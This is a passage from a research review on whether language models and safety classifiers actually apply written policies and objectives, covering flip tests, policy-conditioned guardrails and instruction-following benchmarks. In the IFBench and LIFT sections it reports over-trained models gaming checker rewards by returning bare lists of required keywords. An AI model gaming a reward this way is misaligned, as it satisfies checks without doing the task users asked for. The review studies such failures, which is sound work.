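Li, Zhao and Xiao, a different team from HoE's, tested for this weakness directly in *LPG* (May 2026). They took examples that break a policy and deleted only the violated rule, which changes the correct verdict to "safe". In a separate test, they changed only the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict.

| Model | Verdict became "safe" after removal | Same verdict in every order | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, new orders |
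| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three models trained specially for written policies, did worst when Li and colleagues removed the violated rule. When they removed every rule, all three models called almost everything safe and their F1 scores fell below 6%, so DynaGuard wasn't ignoring the policy altogether. It probably learned to flag conversations that look like violations whenever the prompt contains a list of rules, without reliably checking that the relevant rule is on the list.

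Li and colleagues conclude that the special training weakened an ability that ordinary instruction-following models keep. The probe doesn't establish this, because it doesn't include DynaGuard-8B's own backbone. DynaGuard-8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, so the two can't have been trained from the same base model, and DynaGuard-8B's backbone might have scored 36% before any special training. Li and colleagues also class DynaGuard as a non-reasoning classifier, although it has an optional reasoning mode, and reasoning added 18 points to Qwen3-4B's result.

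The scoring is ambiguous too. If an example counts as a success whenever the final verdict is "safe", a classifier that labels everything safe gets 100%. This matters for Qwen3-4B, whose F1 score with the full policy was 26.9%. If only examples the model first labelled "unsafe" count, each model is judged on a different set, and Qwen3-4B may be judged mostly on blatant violations. Scoring the two verdicts as a pair would solve both problems, because success would require "unsafe" with the rule and "safe" without it. Another rule on the list may also cover the same behaviour, in which case "unsafe" is still correct after the deletion.

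The results on rule order are less negative. DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy, the largest drop, but it still beat plain Qwen3-4B and more often gave the same verdict in every order. Consistency can be misleading, since a classifier that ignores the policy is perfectly consistent. A model that reads its policy should change its verdict when the relevant rule changes and keep it when only the order or wording changes, so a test needs both kinds of change.

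Li and colleagues' classifier, LPG, has to name the rule it predicts the content breaks, and no two of its training examples use the same list of rules. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. This is a very small gain for a model designed to pass such tests, though LPG has half as many parameters. The score combines ordinary and altered examples, so it doesn't show how many pairs LPG got right.

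### One image, two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) applied a proper flip test to image classifiers. Its benchmark has 265 images, and for all but three, the correct verdict is "safe" in some prompts and "unsafe" in others. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity in an educational context, while a family policy bans it everywhere. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them.

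Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. The majority answer was used for each fact, and a program then applied the policy's rule to those facts to label the image. An image's label can therefore change only when the policy changes. The labels aren't perfect, since people who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with them 88–90% of the time.

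Half of the 2,000 test items use 16 policies from families that appeared in training, and the rest use 12 held-out policies. To calculate the pair score, Song and colleagues group the items by image and risk category, find every pair of items whose correct verdicts are opposite, and give credit only if the model gets both right. They then average over the groups.

| Model | Familiar policies: items | Pairs | Held-out policies: items | Pairs |
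| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 7B backbone | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised classifier | 52.1 | 4.2 | 52.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |

On held-out policies, the backbone scores almost exactly like a classifier that ignores the policy. Training raised its pair score from 0.0 to 70.4, so specialised training doesn't have to weaken a model's ability to use a new policy. This comparison is more informative than the DynaGuard one because it includes the model's own backbone.

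Item accuracy still fell on the held-out policies, by 16 points for PolicyShiftGuard-7B and 25 points for the 3B model. GPT-5.4, Gemini and the human judges all did slightly or clearly better on the held-out half, so it probably isn't harder in itself. The two PolicyShiftGuard models were almost equal on familiar policies, and the larger model's advantage appeared only on the held-out ones.

Gemini judged more of the held-out items correctly than PolicyShiftGuard-7B but fewer of the pairs. The pair score leaves out any item without an opposite partner and gives every group equal weight, which is how PolicyShiftGuard-7B can score higher on pairs than on items. A company choosing a classifier for a new policy would need both scores. The held-out policies are new, but they belong to the same seven categories as the training policies.

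### What kind of training helps

PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from images with randomly ordered and relabelled policies. In the second, it sees the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it, with an extra loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

Here, s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and m is a margin. The loss is zero only if the blocking policy raises that score by at least m. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always m.

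The second stage raised the 7B model's pair score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. The improvement came from the pair loss rather than the extra data. Without the pair loss, the second stage lowered the model's average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2. With it, the average rose to 76.9.

Randomising the order of the rules raised the first-stage model's average F1 by 7.2 points but cut its pair score on held-out policies by 9.7. Making a model robust to rule order evidently doesn't train it to detect rule changes.

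Reasoning also gave mixed results. It raised the average pair score of an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 4.4 to 17.8, in line with Li and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B. But PolicyShiftGuard did better when trained to give its verdict immediately than when trained to write out its reasoning first, whereas PACT failed without its written classification. One difference is that PACT's written steps follow a fixed lookup procedure.

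Training on a single policy is much riskier. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues labelled the same images under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that bans even a kiss. They also edited each unsafe image to remove only the offending detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four, because it had learned to call every image safe. Reinforcement learning on the same policy left the scores close to those of the untrained model.

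QwenGuard-7B, a specialised classifier, averaged 32.8 across the five policies, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7. A model that Piao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's training data averaged 45.6, still below the general-purpose model. Training on edited image pairs raised the average to 49.4, less than a point above the general-purpose model. A model can earn these averages without judging the same image correctly under different policies. When Song and colleagues tested for this, the model that had averaged 45.6 got 6.3% of pairs right on their familiar policies and 1.6% on the held-out ones.

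### AdaGuard and the home advantage

Text classifiers are now also trained on examples that differ only in the policy. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, released in September, that judges records of what software agents did. Its training data include the same record under policies with altered permissions, conditions or exceptions, as well as altered records under the same policy. The classifier has to list every rule the agent broke.

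| Model | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, AdaGuard-4B's starting model | 59.00% | 51.57% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.30% | 71.82% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.50% | 76.80% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.10% | 80.11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.10% | 83.06% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each do much better on the test that came with their own training data. DynaGuard would look barely able to apply a written policy if judged only on AdaGuard's test, and AdaGuard-4B would look mediocre on DynaBench alone. The tests differ in content as well as rules, since AdaGuard's consists mostly of agents using tools and DynaBench consists of chatbot conversations. Each model's lower score on the other's test could therefore come from the unfamiliar rules, the unfamiliar kind of text or the way the test's makers labelled the examples.

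AdaGuard-4B gained 20 points on DynaBench over its starting model. Part of that gain may come just from the change of task, because the starting model had learned a fixed list of harms and caught fewer than 2% of DynaBench's violations. Feng and colleagues say this evaluation does not establish zero-shot transfer. They report accuracy on single examples, so a reader can't tell how often AdaGuard is right both before and after a policy change.

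Another way to make a classifier depend on the policy is to pair each record with many policies. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) paired 733 records of agents using websites with 2,195 written policies, giving about 60,000 labelled pairs. Each record appears with about 80 policies on average, and a classifier can't label them all correctly from the record alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model was 90.8% accurate on kinds of website left out of training, compared with 93.3% on kinds included in it.

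To balance the data, Wen and colleagues added randomly chosen policies that the agent had not broken. A random policy about deleting files has little to do with an agent buying a cake, so the model could do fairly well on those pairs by just checking whether the policy and the record share a topic. A harder test would use a policy about buying cakes that the agent obeyed.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes its policy as text. *AprielGuard* (2025), which compares it with several other classifiers, describes it as two open-weight reasoning models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to the report, they were fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss models to apply whatever categories and thresholds the user writes.

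The model comes without a default policy, so anyone who tests it has to supply one. AprielGuard's developers used their own list of risks, while *CourtGuard* (2026) used safety policies from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The resulting score depends on the policy's text as well as on the model. It also can't show whether the model read the policy, because a model that is already good at recognising harmful content would do well under any conventional safety policy without reading it.

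Two other benchmarks focus more on the policy text. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard-8B on policies supplied in the prompt. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for stopping coding assistants from leaking confidential data, gives the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy as ordinary prose and as JSON, a structured data format, with 927 test prompts. The verdicts should be the same in both formats. This checks robustness to format, but a model that ignored the policy would also pass.

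### Negated, irrelevant and reworded descriptions

A researcher who builds a flip test by negating a description should first confirm that the correct verdict reverses. The opposite of "do not offer refunds" is "you may offer refunds", which makes an offer acceptable. "Always offer refunds" is a different rule, which a chatbot would violate by saying nothing about refunds. SALMON's negated principles had a similar problem, since the negation of "concise" was an instruction to avoid the question.

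An irrelevant description should have no effect on the verdict. AdaGuard's training data include extra rules that the agent did not break. The 8B model's accuracy was 88.4% on policies with 51 to 100 rules, close to its overall 89.5%. The long and short policies were paired with different examples, so this is only rough evidence that extra rules reduce accuracy little. Adding rules one by one to the same example would measure the effect directly.

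A model that reads the description should also give the same verdict when the description is paraphrased. On training tasks, Charakorn and colleagues' hypernetwork handled new wordings of the right description but did badly with descriptions of other tasks, as expected of a model that reads its description.

### Flip tests for models that write answers

A model that writes answers gives no verdict to reverse, but a researcher can have it answer the same prompt under two descriptions and score both answers against both. Write s(i, j) for the score that an answer written under description i receives when a judge applies description j. The effect of reading the description is then

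½ · [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

Suppose the question is why leaves change colour, and the descriptions ask for an answer that suits a six-year-old (A) or a botany student (B). These scores, from 1 to 5, are invented:

| | Judged for the six-year-old | Judged for the botany student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written for the six-year-old | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Written for the botany student | 1.5 | 4.5 |

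The effect is ½ · (4.5 + 4.5 − 2.0 − 1.5) = 2.75. If the model had ignored the descriptions and written the same answer both times, the two rows would be identical and the effect would be zero. An answer that is better in general gains the same amount in both columns, so its advantage cancels out, as does a judge's leniency towards one of the descriptions.

The Janus benchmark already has the material for this test, because most of its instructions come with three different system messages and a rubric for each. However, Lee and colleagues did not score the answer given under one system message against the rubrics for the other two, and Yang and colleagues did not run a similar test on MetaAligner.

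PACT's test with randomised rules came closest to a flip test, but each request appeared with only one of the two instructions, to comply or to guide. The result therefore averages over different requests instead of comparing PACT's responses to the same request. Running every request under both instructions would show how often PACT changes its behaviour correctly, and whether its lower score for guiding comes from misreading the policy or from writing less useful guidance.

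Any such test also needs a judge that reads the descriptions. A judge that ignored them would give each answer the same score in both columns, so the measured effect would be zero however well the writer had followed its instructions. The judge should therefore take the flip test first, on fixed answers whose correct ranking people have checked. Zhou and Li's results suggest that finding such a judge is hard, since the best of their 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four less than half the time.

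## Where transfer weakens

A model can read the description of an objective and still fail to meet it. Training may not have covered that kind of requirement, or may have built a habit that conflicts with it. Meeting the objective may also make the answer worse in another way. Some descriptions don't settle what to do in a particular case, so two careful readers would disagree about what they require.

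### Requirements of a new kind

The clearest evidence on new kinds of requirement comes from instructions a program can check, such as "answer in at most 100 words". IFEval, the most popular benchmark of this type, builds all its prompts from 25 templates. By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's constraint templates. They wrote 58 new templates, each with a Python function to check it, and attached them to 300 unreleased user prompts to make the IFBench benchmark. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires a minimum number of different conjunctions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval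 and 28.9% on IFBench.

That gap alone doesn't measure transfer, because the team deliberately included difficult constraints. A model can understand the two-to-one ratio and still miscount. The effect of training on other constraints is more informative. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 separate training constraints, added IFEval's 25, and trained an earlier checkpoint of Tülu with GRPO, using the checkers' results as the reward.

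| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, held out | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| *IFBench: counting* | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| *IFBench: format* | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| *IFBench: words* | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| *IFBench: sentences* | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Training on some constraints clearly improves performance on others. But the team designed the training set to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. As a result, many of the 58 are new constraints of kinds seen in training.

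In further experiments, adding more IFEval templates to the training data while keeping the 29 constraints fixed improved scores on IFEval but affected IFBench less. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied set improves generalisation, though this result supports the claim better for familiar constraints than for new ones. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though no test prompt had more than three.

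Variety within a single constraint also matters. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the test range, so transfer can weaken even when only the number is new. Training on a wider range that included the test range did as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. Leaving out whole categories of constraint had uneven effects. Omitting length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while omitting letter case or format constraints barely changed them, evidently because training on the other categories covers them.

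The training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. One over-trained model, given a profit calculation for a flower shop and a list of required keywords, just repeated the keywords. Adding a general reward model to the checkers brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30, so about three-quarters of the gain on new constraints disappeared.

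Checkable constraints make a clean test because a program can score the response, so no judge has to interpret the same description as the model. Researchers can also list exactly which templates the training contained. But these constraints are a narrow stand-in for values. Fairness comes in degrees and has to be weighed against other qualities, and no short program can recognise it. Much of IFBench measures counting and planning, so a model could fail the two-to-one ratio and still apply "present both sides" sensibly, or the reverse. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints are not easy to check and that theirs can seem contrived.

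### How far the training gains carry

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a benchmark that includes requirements on content. LIFT-Bench asks a model to draft a document on a topic, usually from an outline, with constraints attached to particular sections. A program checks some constraints, such as the number of times a word appears, and a language model judges others, such as whether a section covers the origins of a tournament. Current models do well overall. Kimi K3 had the highest average of the nine main models, at 0.90 out of 1.

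Goldstein and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on IFTrain, the training set of Pyatkin and colleagues, and on LIFT-Train, which was made by the same process as LIFT-Bench. The last two benchmarks in the table use instructions or criteria written by people.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
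| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

They stress that only LIFT-Train improved the last two rows, but those gains are under one point and reported without margins of error, so they are hardly evidence of transfer. The more striking result is that a 40-point gain barely extended beyond the format that produced it.

Rewarding content did prevent degenerate answers. Under IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and some high-scoring answers were just lists of the required words. This did not happen under LIFT-Train, even in a version that had no outlines and whose prompts looked more like IFTrain's.

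Transfer was better between two forms of the same task, documents with outlines and documents without them, which had largely the same types of constraint. Training Qwen3-32B only on documents with outlines improved its performance on documents without outlines 69% as much as mixed training did. Training it only on documents without outlines improved its performance on documents with outlines 47% as much as mixed training did.

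In a smaller experiment, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF, with a judge's rubric score as the reward. It then tested the model on IFEval, whose checkable constraints were not the target of the training. Eight of nine instruction types improved or stayed level, with a gain of 4.5 points on punctuation, but the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Even the gain on AdvancedIF, from 0.756 to 0.795, is uncertain, because the same 81 prompts were used to pick the best of ten checkpoints and to measure the gain. A second judge, scoring fresh answers, found a gain of only 0.023.

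One possible remedy is to train on small changes to a constraint. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the teams behind HoE or LPG) uses a language model to alter each constraint in three ways. For example, "at most 100 words" might become "at most 150 words", which allows every answer the original allows; "80 to 150 words", which overlaps with the original; or "more than 100 words", which contradicts it. An answer of 120 words is wrong under the original but right under all three alternatives, so the model being trained has to attend to the exact limit.

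DPO on pairs built from IFEval's instructions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench, and pairs built from IFBench's training split raised it to 34.9%. The IFEval pairs also raised accuracy from 50.9% to 55.4% on FollowBench, which includes constraints that code can't check. But AutoIF, an earlier way of generating training data, reached 31.3% on IFBench, 0.7 points below the IFEval pairs, which is a difference of about two answers on a test of 294 prompts. The gains are real but modest. PolicyShiftGuard similarly improved on held-out policies but remained less accurate on them than on familiar ones.

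### Objectives contrary to habit

Alignment training rewards correct answers, tidy lists and well-commented code. A model has to overcome those habits to follow a description that calls for the opposite. *Inverse IFEval* (ByteDance and three universities, September 2025) has 1,012 such requests of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. In one, the model must get exactly five of ten easy questions right. In another, it must write three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively.

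The table gives some of the English scores.

| Model | Wrong answers on request | Typos on request | Code without comments | Flawed questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 90.3 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5, high | 75.3 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 82.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 58.4 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 5.9 |
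| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 21.9 | 35.7 | 85.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 72.0 | 17.8 |

The paper attributes the low scores to "cognitive inertia", the pull of patterns learned in fine-tuning, and argues that thinking before answering helps a model resist it. Reasoning models were far better at giving wrong answers on request. But getting exactly five of ten questions wrong also takes planning and counting, which reasoning helps with too. A useful control would be to ask the model to answer only five of the ten questions, which requires the same counting but no deliberate errors. Omitting comments also goes against habit but takes little planning, and the instruct version of Qwen3-235B scored 85.4 on it. So habit may be a weak obstacle when the request is easy to carry out.

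The last column measures judgement rather than the ability to follow a contrary description. One of its questions asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days, at 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good model should point this out, though no instruction asks it to. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B did much worse here than the instruct version. The benchmark's overall average combines scores for both abilities.

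The change in rankings is better evidence that habits matter. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B came fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. General difficulty can't explain this fall because it affects every model. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, the thinking version scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese, although the benchmark's makers translated the questions between the two languages. The model could therefore do the task, but did not do it reliably when prompted in English.

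The researchers also had to adapt the judges to contrary criteria. The benchmark's first judge agreed with expert verdicts 88% of the time. Agreement rose to 98% after the researchers chose a judge model and prompt template for each type of request and added worked examples.

These models date from 2025, so their scores don't indicate how current models perform. A related tendency is refusal. CoSAlign reduced it by training on safety configs that allow risky content, whereas reasoning needs no new training data.

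### When one quality moves another

An answer can satisfy its description and get worse in some other way, as MetaAligner's answers did when the prompt added "fair".

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures such side effects with formulas instead of a language-model judge. It scores a text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The four scores place the text at a point in space, and a rewriting request asks the model to move it to another point. Three numbers then describe the result:

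steering error = distance between the requested point and the actual one

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

side effects = error at right angles to that direction / distance moved

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model produces 0.6 on both. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the text is slightly too easy. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty did.

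Models had large side effects on requests that each changed three of the four qualities. Even the best model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718. Larger models were better at changing a quality by the right amount, but size did little to reduce side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version.

Transfer weakens partly because qualities of text tend to occur together. When asked for harder text, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The formulas don't require this link, since the difficulty formula uses sentence length and syllables and the formality formula uses parts of speech.

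Side effects, such as extra formality when a user asks for harder text, remained severe even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else, so underspecified prompts don't fully explain them. Sampling several attempts and keeping the best worked better than adding this instruction. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error than a single attempt by any model tested, so the model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031, and picking the best attempt requires a reliable score for every quality.

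Reinforcement learning on steering error, using only difficulty and formality, cut the 8B model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119. It did not reduce side effects, which went from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects.

The paper also reports that training on requests to change one quality generalised to requests for two opposed changes. The evidence is that the gap in side effects between opposed and matching requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. However, the gap shrank mainly because side effects on matching requests, the easier kind, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on opposed requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

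Chen and colleagues address conflict between objectives during training. At each step, their method takes the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients and adds a correction towards the update that most helps whichever objective would otherwise gain least. The correction can overshoot and favour an objective the user considers minor, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. If the user weights two objectives 80/20 and the correction is split 30/70, capping leaves 30/20, which rescales to 60/40. The cap has no effect when the whole correction goes to the minor objective, because rescaling returns that objective's share to 100%.

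In theory, the method converges to a point where no small change to the parameters would improve every objective. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier reward-free methods on summarisation and safety tasks. But the method needs preference data for each objective, so it can't resolve a conflict with an objective that first appears in a prompt.

### Many requirements at once

Adding requirements lowers an all-or-nothing score even if the requirements don't interfere with each other. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently, meets ten of them together only 35% of the time. LIFT-Bench avoids this problem by scoring each requirement separately. In the table, the first two columns are for short documents with an outline, and the last column averages the tasks without an outline.

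| Model | Few constraints per section | Most constraints per section | No outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The strongest models lost only a few points as constraints accumulated, while GPT-5 nano lost a third of its score. Its decline was steeper for constraints that needed a judge than for those a program could check. Goldstein and colleagues then kept the number of constraints in one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. Each step up in density reduced that section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. Weaker models therefore follow a requirement less well when the document contains more unrelated ones.

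Goldstein and colleagues describe tasks without an outline as the hardest, even though they contain far fewer constraints. These tasks were hardest for the frontier models, but GPT-5 nano did better on them, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.59 on the other tasks.

Some of the decline may come from the instructions rather than the model. The software that generates LIFT-Bench avoids certain clashes between constraints of the same type but never checks all of a task's constraints against one another. In the paper's example, one section must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. A model that writes natural German will use "Turnier" and lose the point. More constraints create more chances for such clashes.

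### When the text does not settle the case

Suppose the description is "use words that a six-year-old knows", and an answer about autumn leaves mentions chlorophyll but explains it as "the green stuff in leaves". One reader accepts this because the child can follow it, while another rejects it because the child didn't know the word. The description supports both readings, so neither verdict shows a failure to follow it. An answer that uses "catabolism" without explanation fails on either reading.

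Long, carefully written specifications have the same problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave. Frequent violations by all five models were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios that produced high disagreement. In many of these scenarios, principles in the specification directly conflicted. A model in that position must violate one of the principles, so the violation rate partly reflects conflicts in the specification.

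In other scenarios, very different answers all passed the compliance check because the document gave no reason to prefer one. Three frontier models also agreed only moderately when judging whether answers complied. The researchers traced some of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles and their wording.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in shorter texts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 written criteria to research reports. The models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or about depth. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a criterion is ambiguous, since one model may have made a mistake.

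Agreement between samples doesn't prove that a text is clear. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes models turning a programming task into formal specifications in different languages. The task was to check whether one word, or a rotation of it, appears inside another, and the description didn't specify how to handle an empty word. Most specifications within each language agreed, but the most common reading differed between languages. This difference exposed the gap, which more samples in a single language would not have done.

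*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of valid answers a question has from the number a particular model can produce. Larger models tend to find more of them. The study concerns questions, but the distinction also applies to objectives. A small model that can produce only one reading of "suits a six-year-old" will apply it consistently and seem to have understood a clear instruction. A larger model may waver because it recognises two readings.

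To tell whether a failure comes from the model or the description, researchers can first give the description and the case to several people who haven't seen the model's answer. If they agree on an answer and the model gives a different one, the model failed to follow the description. If they disagree with each other, researchers need to clarify the description before scoring the model on that case.

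A second check is to add the missing sentence to the description. The researcher runs the autumn-leaves question once with "a hard word is fine if you explain it" and once with "avoid hard words even if you could explain them". If the model mentions chlorophyll only under the first version, it can follow the rule once the text states it. If it gives the same answer both times, clearer wording won't fix the problem. This flip test on a single clause also shows the description's author which clause was missing.

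## Whether the ability comes from objective training or from pretraining

There are two main explanations for how a model can follow an unfamiliar description. One is meta-learning, in which training on many described objectives teaches the model a general skill of turning a description into a standard. The other is that the model already learned what "concise" and "fair" mean in pretraining, and later training only got it to use this knowledge. A developer who accepts the first explanation should write thousands of varied objectives, while one who accepts the second should look for a better pretrained model.

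### Four premises of the meta-learning explanation

The meta-learning explanation depends on four premises:

1. Training on varied objectives improves results on held-out ones.
2. The gain is larger than the gain from training on the same answers without descriptions.
3. The trained model does better than a strong model that only has the description in its prompt.
4. The gain grows with the variety of the training objectives.

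There is good evidence that training improves results on held-out objectives. RewardAnything scored 10.6 points above its backbone on new principles, and training on other constraints raised Tülu's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But in both cases, many of the held-out objectives were of kinds that the training covered. Yang and colleagues did not test the backbone of MetaAligner's corrector, so there is no such evidence for MetaAligner.

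Descriptions seem to add something beyond the answers, but the evidence is uneven. Yu and colleagues found that RewardAnything lost 14.5 points without principles. Janus gained 0.29 points over training on ordinary answers, but descriptions accounted for only 0.16 of them. MetaAligner has no version trained without descriptions for comparison.

An older result on instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with responses, is a reason for caution. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) reduced the task definitions to information about the allowed outputs. Models trained on these definitions did about as well as those trained on the originals. With little training data, instruction tuning reached 43% exact matches on zero-shot classification, compared with 42.6% for a random baseline and 30% for the untuned T5 model. The tuned model may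 therefore have learned little more than which outputs were allowed. This shortcut doesn't apply directly to an objective such as brevity, which has no list of allowed outputs, but a model could similarly learn the general form of a good answer.

Prompting a strong model often works as well as objective training. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than RewardAnything on RABench, although its own rankings had helped to set the answer key. On the Janus benchmark, Lee and colleagues report 4.39 for Llama 3 70B Instruct and 4.35 for GPT-4-Turbo, both above the best Janus model's 4.24. GPT-4-Turbo had the advantage of also being the judge, but Llama did not. These models are much larger than Janus, so objective training may still be worthwhile for a small model. The best evidence for objective training is a flip test in which PolicyShiftGuard-7B beat Gemini on pairs under held-out policies, though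 not on single items.

The tests of the premise about variety are the weakest. Tripling the number of system messages per instruction raised the Janus score by only 0.03, and even this gain may come from the new answers that Lee and colleagues added along with the messages. MetaAligner's scaling experiments varied the size of the corrector but always trained it on the same few objectives. Task-diversity theory predicts that coverage matters more than the number of objectives, but neither set of experiments varied coverage while holding the number fixed.

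### What pretraining may already supply

The idea that a model can generalise from trained tasks to new ones became prominent in 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained a Google model, FLAN, on existing language datasets rewritten as instructions. Sanh, Webson and colleagues did something similar with a model named T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Both teams held out whole types of task and found that training on the others improved performance on the held-out types. This work inspired Lee and colleagues' Janus, which applies the same idea to preferences instead of tasks.

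The results from FLAN and T0 fit either explanation. Training on many tasks may have taught the models to use instructions, or it may have brought out abilities they already had. FLAN's training helped on held-out tasks only when the pretrained model was large, and it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Varied training was therefore not enough, although Wei and colleagues suggested that the small models had used up their capacity on the training tasks.

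Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made a more direct case for pretraining in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared pretrained models with their aligned versions and found that the two ranked candidate next tokens almost identically at most positions. Their method, URIAL, gets a pretrained model to answer like an assistant using a carefully written prompt and a few worked examples, without changing its parameters.

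Two models can agree on most tokens and still behave very differently, because a single early token can determine whether a model refuses or complies. URIAL's examples also demonstrate ordinary helpful answers, so they show that a pretrained model can produce such answers on request, but not that it will follow an unusual objective.

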